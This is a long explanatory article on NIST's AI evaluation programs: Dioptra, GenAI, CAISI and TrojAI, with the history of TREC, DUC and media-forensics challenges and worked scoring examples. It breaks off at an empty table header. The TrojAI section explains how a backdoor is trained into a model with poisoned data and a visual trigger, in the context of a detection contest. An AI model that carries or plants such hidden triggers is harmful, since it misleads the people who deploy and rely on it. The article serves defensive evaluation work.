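# NIST's open testbeds and evaluation challenges, from Dioptra to the GenAI program

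## What NIST does and how a public test of AI works

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the United States government's measurement agency and part of the Department of Commerce. Most of its work is outside artificial intelligence, such as keeping the national standards for quantities like mass and time, calibrating instruments and selling reference materials. For AI, it offers Dioptra, a free software platform that anyone can use to attack a machine learning model and record how well the model holds up. It also runs GenAI, a series of public challenges in which some teams produce synthetic content and others try to distinguish it from human work.

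According to NIST (2009), Congress founded the agency in 1901 because American industry had a second-rate measurement system that lagged behind those of Britain and Germany. NIST offers nearly 600 calibration services and more than 1,100 Standard Reference Materials, according to a strategy presentation by the agency (NIST, 2026). A reference material is a sample whose composition NIST has certified. Laboratories buy and measure these samples to find out how far off their own instruments are. A set of texts whose origin is known can be used in much the same way to test an AI detector.

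NIST cannot compel anyone to use its testbeds or enter its challenges. According to IEEE's *NIST*, a short profile from the engineering association, the agency neither regulates industries nor enforces mandatory standards. A company therefore faces no penalty if its detector does badly in a NIST challenge, and it can choose not to enter. Because entry is voluntary, the best score in a challenge is only the best among the participants.

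### Which part of NIST runs what

The Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), one of NIST's research laboratories, runs GenAI. It also leads the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organizations that build or use AI, and ARIA, a program that assesses the risks and impacts of AI systems. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a part of ITL that works with companies on practical security problems, built Dioptra.

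A separate office tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The latest change followed a September 2026 order that told federal agencies to drop the term "artificial intelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). Nearly all of the center's published work carries the name CAISI.

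CAISI picks the models it tests and decides what to publish, whereas GenAI publishes its task in advance and takes submissions from teams around the world. In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) lists CAISI's automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and its national security tests in the cyber, chemical and biological domains. Agreements with frontier labs give CAISI access to models before and after release, and the two sides share results in confidence.

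### From the 2023 framework to the 2026 consortium

NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework on January 26, 2023. Congress had asked for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and its use is voluntary. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. "Measure" covers the tools and methods, quantitative or otherwise, that an organization uses to analyze and track the risks it has identified. The framework does not supply these tools itself, and Dioptra is one attempt to provide them.

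President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI set a deadline for NIST to help provide environments for testing AI models. NIST released version 1.0 of Dioptra on July 26, 2024, 270 days after the order, and SC Media reported that the release met this requirement and supported the "Measure" function. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media that open development of Dioptra had started in 2022, so the order may have sped up the project but did not start it.

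The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the Biden order, as The National recalled, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. A second order, issued within days and published in the Federal Register (2025), directs officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order, and directs agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy of "global AI dominance". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) predates the Biden order and remained in place after its revocation, but NIST is now revising it. According to a note above NIST's online edition of the framework, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change.

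The same plan calls for support for "the science of measuring and evaluating AI models", and NIST's March 2026 slides list both GenAI and ARIA under that item. So the testing programs continued the same work under a new policy.

A Federal Register notice of November 2, 2023, set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which brought together more than 280 organizations. Its task was to develop a new measurement science to promote the "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium. The sentence about measurement science is almost unchanged, but it now ends with "the development and use of AI". According to FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name*, the renaming was the first news of the consortium in some time.

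Six task groups now divide the work:

- One group writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing and evaluating AI, which then go to private standards bodies.
- Another builds a tool kit for annotating risks and impacts, for use in ARIA.
- A third collects open questions in the science of AI evaluation.
- BENGAL, a joint effort with the intelligence community's research agency IARPA, looks at weaknesses of large language models such as flawed reasoning and leaks of sensitive information.
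- The documentation group produces templates for describing datasets, models and tests.
- The chemical and biological security group, a holdover from the old consortium, shares methods for measuring AI in those fields.

NIST's descriptions of the six groups mention neither GenAI nor Dioptra. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST expected work to resume in earnest in August 2026. It also prescribes what members may say in public about their role, including a sentence that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium", so membership does not mean that NIST has approved a member's products.

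### Money and staff since 2025

Kevin Stine, the director of ITL, told an advisory board in early 2026 that NIST had lost more than 700 positions since Trump took office. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) put ITL's own loss at about 89 people, with 289 remaining, which means the laboratory lost nearly a quarter of its staff in a year. Stine said the remaining resources would go to a narrower set of priorities, led by emerging technologies and the administration's own aims.

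Laboratory funding fell less sharply, by $13.25 million to $843.9 million in fiscal year 2026. In March, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) listed critical and emerging technologies, which include AI, among the areas NIST would protect from that cut. For 2027, the administration requested $729.2 million. A House markup was slightly lower, at $725.4 million, and Gates and Szakal reported in June 2026 that the House and Senate had not yet reconciled their versions.

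AI is the exception to the decline. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the AI line rises from $51.0 million in 2025 to $56.0 million in 2026 and a requested $73.0 million in 2027. Its positions rise from 81 to 93 to 127 over the same years. Almost all of the new money requested for 2027 is for CAISI, whose budget would grow from $11 million to $27 million (Gates and Szakal give $28 million). That would leave about $46 million for everything else on the line, about the same as in 2026. Money was not the only constraint, since NIST committed only $38.2 million of its $51.0 million for AI in 2025.

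How much of this affected GenAI or Dioptra is unknown, since no public record ties a cut or a departure to either one. The submission's control table has no line for either, and Dioptra's funding might come from the cybersecurity line, which the request would trim, as easily as from the AI line. CyberScoop's account of the departures does not break them down by program. The best evidence that GenAI survived is that NIST lists October 2026 launches for two new GenAI challenges, one on text and one on image watermarks.

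### Testbeds and challenges

Dioptra is a **testbed**, a software or hardware environment in which people can run, record and repeat experiments on a system. Users install it on their own machines, choose the model, data, attack and defense, and keep the results without having to report anything to NIST. This makes a testbed useful to a hospital or bank with a model it cannot share. Because each user chooses the set-up, two users who report "accuracy under attack" may have measured different things, and readers can compare their figures only if both published their full set-up.

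GenAI is an **evaluation challenge**, in which many teams submit systems or outputs for the same task and one organizer scores them all by the same rules. The teams don't choose the data or the metric, so their scores are comparable.

The **test set** is the items on which the organizer scores the systems, for example 1,000 short articles. The **ground truth** is the correct answer for each item. When the question is whether a machine wrote a text, the organizer has to get the ground truth from records of how the text was produced, because no one can determine it just by reading. This works well for a text written entirely by a model but less well for one that a person drafted and a model polished, so the organizer has to decide in advance whether to include such mixed texts.

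A **leaderboard** is the public ranking of the submissions. It gives teams a reason to take part. But a team that may submit fifty times can keep whatever changes happen to raise its score, and will slowly fit its system to that test set without getting better at the task. Organizers therefore limit the number of submissions or save part of the data for a final round.

**Sequestered data** are test data that the organizer keeps hidden from participants so that no one can train a system on them. In the strictest arrangement, teams hand over their systems and the organizer runs them on the hidden items. In a looser, cheaper arrangement, the organizer sends out the items and withholds only the answers, but teams can then study the items. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation platform relies on exclusive, sequestered data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, July 2026).

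Sequestering mainly guards against **contamination**, the presence of test material in a model's training data. Contamination inflates the score because the model has, in effect, already seen the questions. It can happen without anyone cheating, because developers train large models on text gathered from the web, which eventually includes a popular public test, often with its answers. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that built a chemistry test with CAISI, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests and that governments therefore need their own.

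### Scoring a detector

A detector in a challenge like GenAI usually gives each text a score between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning the text is more likely to be AI-generated. To classify the texts, someone has to choose a threshold and flag every text that scores above it. The **true positive rate** is the share of AI texts that are flagged, and the **false positive rate** is the share of human texts that are flagged.

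Take six texts. The three AI texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the three human texts score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The two rates depend on where the threshold lies:

| Threshold | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
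| 0.15 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.67 |

No threshold classifies every text correctly, because one human text (0.5) scores higher than one AI text (0.4). A threshold low enough to catch every AI text also falsely flags that human text, and avoiding this error means missing an AI text. Which error is worse depends on the use, and a challenge organizer cannot know that for everyone.

**AUC** avoids the choice. It is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. With $m$ AI texts scoring $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and $n$ human texts scoring $h_1, \dots, h_n$, one compares every possible pair and counts a tie as half a win:

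$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[a_i > h_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = h_j]\right)$$

Pairing each of the three AI texts with each of the three human texts gives nine pairs. The AI texts at 0.9 and 0.6 score higher than all three human texts, which accounts for six pairs. The AI text at 0.4 scores higher than the human texts at 0.2 and 0.1 but lower than the one at 0.5. The AI text therefore has the higher score in 8 of the 9 pairs, for an AUC of 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUC of around 0.5. AUC stands for "area under the curve" because it is also the area under the line that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold.

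With only six texts, a single score can change the AUC a lot. If the human text at 0.5 had scored 0.3 instead, the AUC would have risen from 0.89 to a perfect 1. Real test sets are far larger, but small differences near the top of a leaderboard still call for caution.

A detector with a high AUC can also lead to many false accusations. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 20 of them machine-written, using a detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate. The detector will catch 18 of the 20 but also flag 49 of the 980 honest essays, so nearly three in four flagged students will have done nothing wrong.

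AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their size. Halving all six scores in the example leaves AUC at 0.89, but a user who flags everything above 0.5 would then flag nothing.

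## The competitions that set the pattern, in search, summarization and doctored images

NIST ran contests of this kind for decades before GenAI, and researchers call the format the **common task method**. Teams work on the same data, and a neutral organizer scores them all on the same metric without revealing the answers. The teams then meet at a workshop to explain their methods, so lower-ranked teams can learn what the winner did differently.

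### Speech recognition from 1987

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began organizing most of its speech and language work this way in 1987. In a 2011 conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the linguist Mark Liberman wrote that the practice started as a safeguard against fraud but proved more valuable as a way for researchers to communicate. When a lab records its own test sentences, chooses its own measure and reports its own score, outsiders can't tell how hard the test was, even if the lab is honest.

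NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, supplied the test material and the rules. Pallett (1987), in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, described the first round, in which Carnegie Mellon University and the research company BBN took part. Speakers at Texas Instruments had read out sentences about naval operations, and the bureau picked 100 recordings for each of two kinds of system. Systems meant to work for any speaker had to transcribe ten sentences from each of ten speakers, while systems trained on particular voices had to transcribe 25 from each of four. The original plan was for 1,200 sentences for each kind of system, but the labs and DARPA agreed that 100 were enough, partly because processing took so long. In a live version of the test, with visitors speaking into a microphone, the systems processed only three to five sentences in half an hour.

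Many of Pallett's rules are about counting. A sentence was correct only if the system got every word right and added none. Labs could not leave out sentences that their systems had failed to parse. Hong Kong counted as one word and Bering Strait as two. Without these rules, two labs with identical transcripts could have reported different scores.

The 1987 round fell short of the later standard. Each lab scored its own output with its own software, then sent the results to the bureau. The labs also knew more about the test than they should have, a problem researchers would now call contamination. Pallett forbade them to tune their systems to the test sentences but let them reuse the sentences to compare grammars, algorithms and system designs, and conceded that this extensive use "constitutes training on test material". In some cases the labs had also fitted their grammars to the full set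 of 2,200 sentences from which the bureau drew the test.

Speech researchers came to rely on a single number, the **word error rate**:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the system replaced with a wrong one, $D$ the number it dropped, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words the person said. If someone says "show all ships near Hawaii" and the system writes "show small ships near", it has replaced one word and dropped another, so the word error rate is 2/5, or 40%.

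By the late 1990s the tests had moved from sentences read aloud to broadcast news. In *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*, Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998) reported a lowest error rate of 13.5%, down about a sixth from 16.2% a year earlier, although some of the drop could reflect easier recordings. Mark Przybocki, a co-author of that paper, links these tests to the present ones. In *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025) thank him for his support and guidance.

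### How TREC tests a search system

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) applied the method to search. Around 1990, DARPA asked Donna Harman, a NIST researcher, to build a large test collection for one of its programs, and she persuaded the agency to let outsiders use it too. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) reports that the largest collection in common use before TREC held about 12,000 documents. The first TREC, in 1992, used about 750,000.

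Each year TREC sets several tasks, which it calls tracks. In the basic one, known as ad hoc search, a round works like this:

1. NIST chooses a set of documents, such as several years of newspaper articles, and its assessors write topics. A topic is a statement of what someone wants to know, with a short title.
2. Each team runs its search system on every topic and submits a **run**, a ranked list of documents for each topic with the most promising first.
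3. For each topic, NIST takes the top documents from many different runs, traditionally the first 100 from each, and merges them into one pool without duplicates.
4. A human assessor reads every document in the pool and marks it relevant or not relevant.
5. NIST scores the runs against these judgments. The teams discuss the results at a workshop, which NIST (2011) held in November on its campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland.

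The third step, **pooling**, makes the rest practical. In the earliest test collections, people judged every document for every topic, which would take 37.5 million judgments for 750,000 documents and 50 topics. Pooling combines the top results from many different systems, in the hope that nearly every relevant document will appear in at least one system's results. People judge only the pooled documents, and NIST treats all others as irrelevant.

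The usual score is **average precision**. Going down a system's ranking, one stops at each relevant document and works out what share of the documents so far are relevant. One then adds up these shares and divides by $R$, the number of relevant documents the assessors found for the topic:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k} P(k)\,\text{rel}(k)$$

$P(k)$ is the share of relevant documents among the first $k$, and $\text{rel}(k)$ is 1 if the document at rank $k$ is relevant and 0 if it isn't. A relevant document that the system never retrieves adds nothing to the sum but still counts in $R$. The mean of this score over all topics is **mean average precision**, or MAP.

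### A pool of five documents

Suppose two systems, A and B, search 1,000 documents for one topic, and the organizer pools the top three from each. A ranks documents 1, 2 and 3 highest, and B ranks 2, 4 and 5 highest. Document 2 appears in both lists, so the pool has five documents. The assessor reads these five and judges 1, 2 and 4 relevant.

A year later someone tests a new system, C, on the same collection, and it ranks document 8 first. Document 8 is relevant, but no assessor read it because neither A nor B ranked it in their top three. The table shows each system's first five results and its average precision, first with the official judgments and then as if the assessor had also judged document 8.

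| System | First five results | Official score | Score with document 8 judged relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 6, 4 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| B | 2, 4, 5, 1, 7 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| C | 8, 1, 9, 2, 4 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

C's official score is (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 3, or 0.53, because its first relevant document appears to be at rank 2. That score places C last, but it would have come first with one more judgment.

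A real collection has dozens of topics and much deeper pools, so a single missing judgment matters far less. In 1998 the researcher Justin Zobel devised a test of how much the missing judgments matter together. It treats a system that contributed to the pool as if it hadn't, by removing from the official judgments every relevant document that only this system found, then scoring the system again to see how far it falls. In the example, only A had document 1 in its top three, and without that document A's score would fall from 0.87 to 0.45.

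Zobel found that pooling missed many relevant documents, especially for topics that had a lot of them, but the effect on scores was small. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) recount in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* that the average change was 0.5% for one early TREC collection and 2.2% for another. A stricter version of the test, which removes everything that only one research group found, gave changes of 0.8% and 1.1% for two later collections. Scores change by about as much when a different assessor judges the documents, so researchers considered the collections safe to reuse. Two collections for searching across languages had larger changes, of 6.3% and 8.0%, because few teams had entered in some of the languages.

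Disagreement between assessors is a second weakness, and critics have asked whether a test can be based on one person's opinion of relevance. NIST has answered, in slides on this kind of evaluation, that the goal is to compare systems and that the scores are relative. A strict assessor lowers every system's score, but the ranking can stay much the same. A MAP of 0.3, or its distance from a perfect 1, is therefore a poor guide to how satisfied a user would be.

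### Where pooling broke down

NIST could not pay assessors to read ever more documents, so pools did not grow with the collections. In 2005 TREC used AQUAINT, a collection of 1,033,461 news articles, about twice as many as in the previous collection, and pooled only the top 55 documents from each of 50 runs. NIST still expected a good pool because the runs were unusually varied.

One of them came from Chris Buckley of Sabir Research. TREC had used the same 50 topics before, on older articles, so Buckley's system could use the articles that assessors had marked relevant then. For each topic, it searched the new collection using the 250 terms that occurred most often in those articles. The run scored only slightly above the median. But of the 2,750 documents it put into the pool, about 405 were relevant documents that no other run had contributed, a higher proportion than for any earlier run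 on TREC's main collections. Under the stricter test, its score fell by 23%, from 0.266 to 0.202. The next largest fall was 12%, and the other runs' scores fell by 8% or less.

Buckley and three NIST researchers worked out why. Most search systems reasonably give the highest ranks to documents that contain the words of the topic's title. In a small collection these documents soon run out and the systems move on to others, but a large collection has enough of them to fill the whole pool, so relevant articles that use different words never reach an assessor. Buckley's run had found some of these articles because it searched for many other terms.

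An unjudged relevant document can lower a system's score but not raise it, so a paper that reports beating the published TREC results on such a collection is still right. Systems that contributed to the pool can also still be compared fairly with one another. But a new kind of system, such as one that searches by meaning instead of by words, may score worse than the old ones even if it is better. Buckley and colleagues found no sign of this bias in TREC's earlier main collections, though they thought it very likely in the web collections of 2004 and 2005, which were much larger than AQUAINT.

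Buckley and colleagues also looked at ways to use assessors' time better. One method gives priority to whichever system has just supplied a relevant document, and moves on when it supplies an irrelevant one. With as many judgments as a pool of depth 50 would need, this method found 79% of the relevant documents in the official pool, while assessors read only 48% of the irrelevant ones. That would let NIST look about twice as deep for the same money. They judged this improvement too small for very large collections.

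### What TREC was worth

NIST commissioned RTI International, a research institute, to estimate the economic return on TREC from 1991 to 2009. The study, by Rowe and colleagues, estimated that researchers received between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits for every dollar that NIST and its partners invested. NIST has since used this figure to argue that challenge problems drive technology.

RTI first asked researchers what they would have spent without TREC, but few could say. It then used contingent valuation, a survey technique that economists use for things without a market price, such as clean air. RTI asked respondents whether TREC had been worth at least a certain sum to their organization. It raised the sum after a "yes" and lowered it after a "no" until the answer changed.

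The opening sum depended on the size of the organization. RTI put a researcher's annual cost at about $146,000 and counted half of that for each researcher. It then added an annual fee of about $200,000 for companies or $20,000 for universities, the price of joining an organization that supplies language data, and multiplied the total by the years of use. A company with ten researchers and ten years of TREC use would first be asked whether TREC had been worth at least $9.3 million to it. The opening sum in such a game can bias the final answer towards it, and RTI acknowledged that it could not correct for this.

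RTI used 93 of the 404 responses, those from people who said they worked for American organizations. Sixty-one of these people were at universities and 28 at companies. To estimate the benefit to organizations that had not answered, RTI assumed they gained as much per dollar of research spending as those that had.

| | Respondents' organizations only | Scaled up to the whole country |
|---|---|---|
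| Benefits, in 2009 dollars | $105.1 million | $153.0 million |
| Costs, in 2009 dollars | $30.0 million | $30.0 million |
| Benefits, discounted at 7% a year | $53.3 million | $80.7 million |
| Costs, discounted at 7% a year | $15.9 million | $15.9 million |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | $3.35 | $5.07 |

Discounting makes a dollar in a later year count for less than one in 1991, and it lowers the ratio here because the costs came early.

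Several choices push the result up. People who had benefited from TREC were more likely to answer, as Rowe and colleagues point out, and 91 of the 93 had used its test collections. The study counts the teams' fees and travel but not their working hours. It also assumes that without NIST nobody would have started a similar program within 18 years, although the researchers thought another government agency might eventually have done so.

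The ratio leaves out the benefits to people who use search engines, which lowers it. Respondents guessed that a web search in 2009 took about half as long as in 1999, and on average credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. From these answers, RTI calculated that Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching without TREC. RTI kept this number out of the ratio because it doubted that anyone could estimate TREC's share accurately, and that doubt seems justified. The $3.35 figure is not precise to the cent. It is best read as the value that satisfied users put on TREC when asked, and it is fairly good evidence that the program paid for itself.

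### Summaries at the Document Understanding Conference

In 2001 NIST extended the method from finding documents to summarizing them, with the Document Understanding Conference (DUC). Participation grew from 15 research groups to more than three dozen in the first six years, according to *DUC in context*, a review of the series.

Summaries are harder to score than search results because two good summaries of the same articles may have hardly a sentence in common. DUC therefore collected several human summaries for each topic. According to NIST's *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures*, an assessor thought up each of that year's 45 topics and chose 25 relevant articles from AQUAINT, the collection of Associated Press, New York Times and Xinhua stories that had caused the trouble at TREC. Four assessors, including the one who had chosen the topic, each wrote a summary of about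 250 words. The systems had to do the same without human help, and NIST cut off anything beyond 250 words. A typical topic, from the year before, called for theories about the causes and effects of global warming and the arguments against them.

NIST's assessors graded every machine summary for its language and for how well it answered the topic. A program called ROUGE also compared it with human summaries. One version of ROUGE counts pairs of neighboring words. If a person wrote "the storm closed the port" and a system wrote "the storm closed two ports", each sentence has four such pairs and they share two, "the storm" and "storm closed", for a score of 0.5. ROUGE takes little effort to run, so teams could use it themselves. But a summary that expresses the same facts in other words gets a low score, so NIST needed human graders as well. NIST also set up ROUGE so that human and machine summaries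 could be compared by score, which gave teams a human level to aim for.

GenAI later reused DUC material for its first challenge. Iyer and colleagues cite only the DUC website, without a year, but their description fits DUC 2007. The GenAI pilot had 45 topics with about 25 articles each, and four people had summarized every topic, which matches the 180 human summaries counted by Lee and Iyer (2025) in *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results*. DUC 2006, by contrast, had 50 topics, according to NIST. *DUC 2005 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* lists 25 to 50 articles per topic, taken from the Financial Times and the Los Angeles Times.

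The instructions to GenAI's teams also repeat those of DUC 2007 almost word for word, but DUC 2006 had set the same task, so the wording doesn't show which year's topics NIST used. NIST could have taken 45 of the 50 topics from 2006, but the 2007 set fits without assuming that any were left out, so it is very probably the source. Either way, people wrote the summaries long before ChatGPT existed, so they can't have used it.

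### From edited photographs to deepfakes

DARPA's Media Forensics program, which began in 2016, paid for research on detecting manipulated images and video, and NIST ran the tests. The first full round, in 2017, was called the Nimble Challenge, and the series was renamed the Media Forensics Challenge (MFC) in 2018. Image editors working for the program altered photographs and videos and logged each step, and these logs supplied the ground truth.

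The challenge had several tasks:

- In manipulation detection, a system gives each image or video a score for how likely it is that someone has altered it. NIST computes the AUC from these scores, as it now does for text in GenAI.
- Localization asks where the alteration is. The system marks the pixels it suspects, and NIST compares them with the pixels the editor really changed.
- In splice detection, the system gets two images and has to decide whether part of one has ended up in the other.
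- For provenance, the system gets one image and a large collection, and has to find the images that went into it and reconstruct the order of the edits.

At first, people made most of the fakes with editing software. In 2018 NIST added tasks with images and video from generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of neural networks in which one learns to produce fakes and the other learns to recognize them. The best-known fakes made with such methods are deepfakes, in which a person appears to say or do something they never did. A detector trained to find the edges of a pasted object may be of little use against an image generated entirely by a network, so a good score on the older tasks does not guarantee a good score on the newer ones.

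The original challenge mainly served DARPA-funded teams, though others could enter. OpenMFC, which succeeded it in 2020, was open to researchers in general and had a public leaderboard. It kept the task of finding edited images, set separate tasks for deepfakes, and later added steganography, the hiding of messages inside images. NIST used much the same format in TrojAI, a contest to find hidden backdoors in models.

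Some of the staff also went on to GenAI. The team list that Lee and Iyer presented in 2025 includes Haiying Guan, who led OpenMFC, and George Awad, who runs TREC's offshoot for video. In MFC, the organizers arranged for the fakes, and only detection teams competed. The main change in GenAI is that outside teams can also compete at making the fakes, so detection teams face opponents who are trying to beat them.

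### Do shared metrics speed research up or narrow it?

Some of the best evidence that contests drive progress comes from running newer systems on an old test. In 1997, Buckley and two co-authors did this with the 1992 TREC collection. Rowe and colleagues report that most systems had improved significantly in five years, and that Buckley's own system, SMART, had improved by an average of 20% to 25% a year. Easier questions cannot explain the gain, because the test had not changed, though part of it may come from five years of familiarity with the collection.

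Eric Brewer built the search engine Inktomi on a formula published at TREC, according to an account the economist Hal Varian gave RTI. Around 1994 Brewer, then an assistant professor at Berkeley, was looking for search techniques. Varian, who later joined Google, pointed him to a colleague, who directed him to the formula, which was the work of another Berkeley researcher, William Cooper. The story supports Liberman's view that the contests did the most good by helping researchers communicate, since Brewer needed only the paper and not the rankings.

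None of this shows what would have happened without the contests. Over the same years, computers became faster and the web created a huge demand for search, and there is no comparable field without a contest like TREC to use as a control.

The objection is that teams work on whatever improves their score and neglect the rest. For TREC's web collections of 2004 and 2005, for example, the rules required each team to search with the title words of the topic, and many groups worked on speed instead of new ways to search. Buckley and colleagues found the resulting runs very similar to one another. Those runs determined which documents the assessors read, so the collection favored the same kind of system in later research too. A group with a different approach might have abandoned it after a poor score without anyone knowing.

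Speech recognition had a similar problem. The naval sentences of 1987 could not test how well a system adapted to a new dialect or microphone, although researchers were working on both by the early 1990s. More recently, Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues at Google, which builds such systems, pointed out in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (2021) that even leading systems with impressive benchmark results struggle when the use changes.

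NIST and DARPA responded to such problems, usually by changing the test. DARPA's researchers replaced the naval sentences with a more varied set. TREC added tracks for video, legal documents, genetics and spam, with mixed success. Of the respondents who had used the ad hoc track, 77% called it very important for their research, compared with 16% for the spam track. DUC never relied on ROUGE alone. The bias in AQUAINT was discovered because TREC had accepted an unusual run with a middling score and added its documents to the pool.

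On balance, the contests seem to have sped up work on the tasks they set, but they narrowed that work most when the same test or kind of entry went on for too long. Varian credited TREC with having "revitalized research on information retrieval", but told RTI that it had mattered less for web search since the early 2000s because its collections had not kept up in size with those the search companies were using.

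## TrojAI, a contest to find hidden backdoors in models

In TrojAI, which began in 2020 and has since ended, teams examined trained models to work out which ones contained a backdoor. A **backdoor**, also called a trojan, is hidden behavior trained into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In TREC and the media forensics challenges, teams ran their systems on documents, images or video instead of models.

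NIST explains backdoors with an example about traffic signs. An attacker takes a few pictures of stop signs, adds a yellow square to each, labels them "speed limit sign" and slips them into the training data. The model learns to recognize stop signs from the many ordinary pictures, but it also learns from the few altered ones that a stop sign with a yellow square is a speed limit sign. Anyone who later sticks a yellow square on a real stop sign can make a car that uses this model misread the sign.

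An ordinary accuracy test misses this kind of backdoor. If a buyer tests the model on 10,000 new photographs and none shows a stop sign with a yellow square, the backdoored model will score about as well as a clean one. The buyer would have to guess the trigger to find the problem. The attacker also doesn't need to alter much of the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that succeeded with 0.005% of it altered, or 50 examples in a million.

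### How NIST ran the contest

IARPA paid for TrojAI, and NIST organized the tests with several partner laboratories. IARPA wanted software that could find trojans quickly and accurately before anyone used a model. It focused on finished models because many organizations get their models from someone else and never see the training data. An attacker could, for example, download a popular model from a public repository, train a backdoor into it and upload it again under a similar name.

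For each round, NIST and its partners trained a set of models, about half of them with backdoors, and split the set into three parts. They published the training models with the answers so teams could build detectors, and used hidden test models for the leaderboard. They also hid a third set, the holdout models, to check whether teams had fitted their detectors to the test models through repeated submissions, which teams could make about every 12 hours. The first round had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. By the end of the program, the total had reached 19,264 models.

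Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software packages, and NIST ran them on its own machines with the network disconnected. This is the strictest form of sequestering, and it was harder for the teams because research code often fails to run without its author there to fix it. NIST chose it because the aim was to find backdoors without anyone inspecting the models by hand.

Most entrants were research groups under contract to IARPA, at institutions such as Purdue University, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI). Anyone could enter, but Reese and colleagues admit they had hoped for more involvement from other researchers.

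Making fair test models was difficult because a badly trained model also confuses one sign with another, which can look just like a backdoor from the outside. The effect of an adversarial example, an input altered to fool a model that has no backdoor, can look the same. NIST therefore tried to make its models accurate and hard to fool, so that a detector could not succeed just by identifying poor ones. This left it with 28,235 additional models that either fell short of its accuracy standard or were spares.

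### Cross-entropy, and why the program dropped it

A detector gave each model a probability $p$ that it contained a backdoor. At first NIST ranked the detectors by **cross-entropy loss**, where lower is better:

$$\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\Big]$$

$N$ is the number of models, and $y_i$ is 1 if model $i$ has a backdoor and 0 if it is clean. Only one of the two terms counts for each model, so the loss is $-\ln p$ for a backdoored model and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a clean one. A detector that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

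Suppose two detectors, A and B, examine four models:

| Model | Truth | A | B | B, kept between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Backdoor | 0.80 | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Backdoor | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Clean | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Clean | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| **Cross-entropy** | | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| **AUC** | | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Both detectors rank the backdoored models above the clean ones, so both have a perfect AUC. But B assigns a 0.98 probability of a backdoor to model 3, which is clean. Its loss on that model is $-\ln 0.02$, or 3.9, which makes its average loss worse than guessing. B's developers can lower the average to 0.65 by limiting its probabilities to between 0.1 and 0.9. This doesn't make B any better at detecting backdoors, and it lowers the AUC because models 1, 2 and 3 now tie.

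Teams in TrojAI soon learned this trick and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities. In the second round, a detector from Indiana University had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than chance, but a cross-entropy of 6.19. NIST eventually made AUC the main measure. The change makes sense for a contest about telling backdoored models from clean ones, but a buyer judging a single model still needs a well-calibrated probability, and AUC does not measure calibration.

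### From traffic signs to chatbots

The rounds described in NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* start with image classifiers and move on to text, object detection, malware, game-like navigation and large language models. The table lists some of these rounds and, from the final report, the AUC of one of the better detectors in each.

| Round | What the models did | Models in the round | AUC |
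|---|---|---|---|
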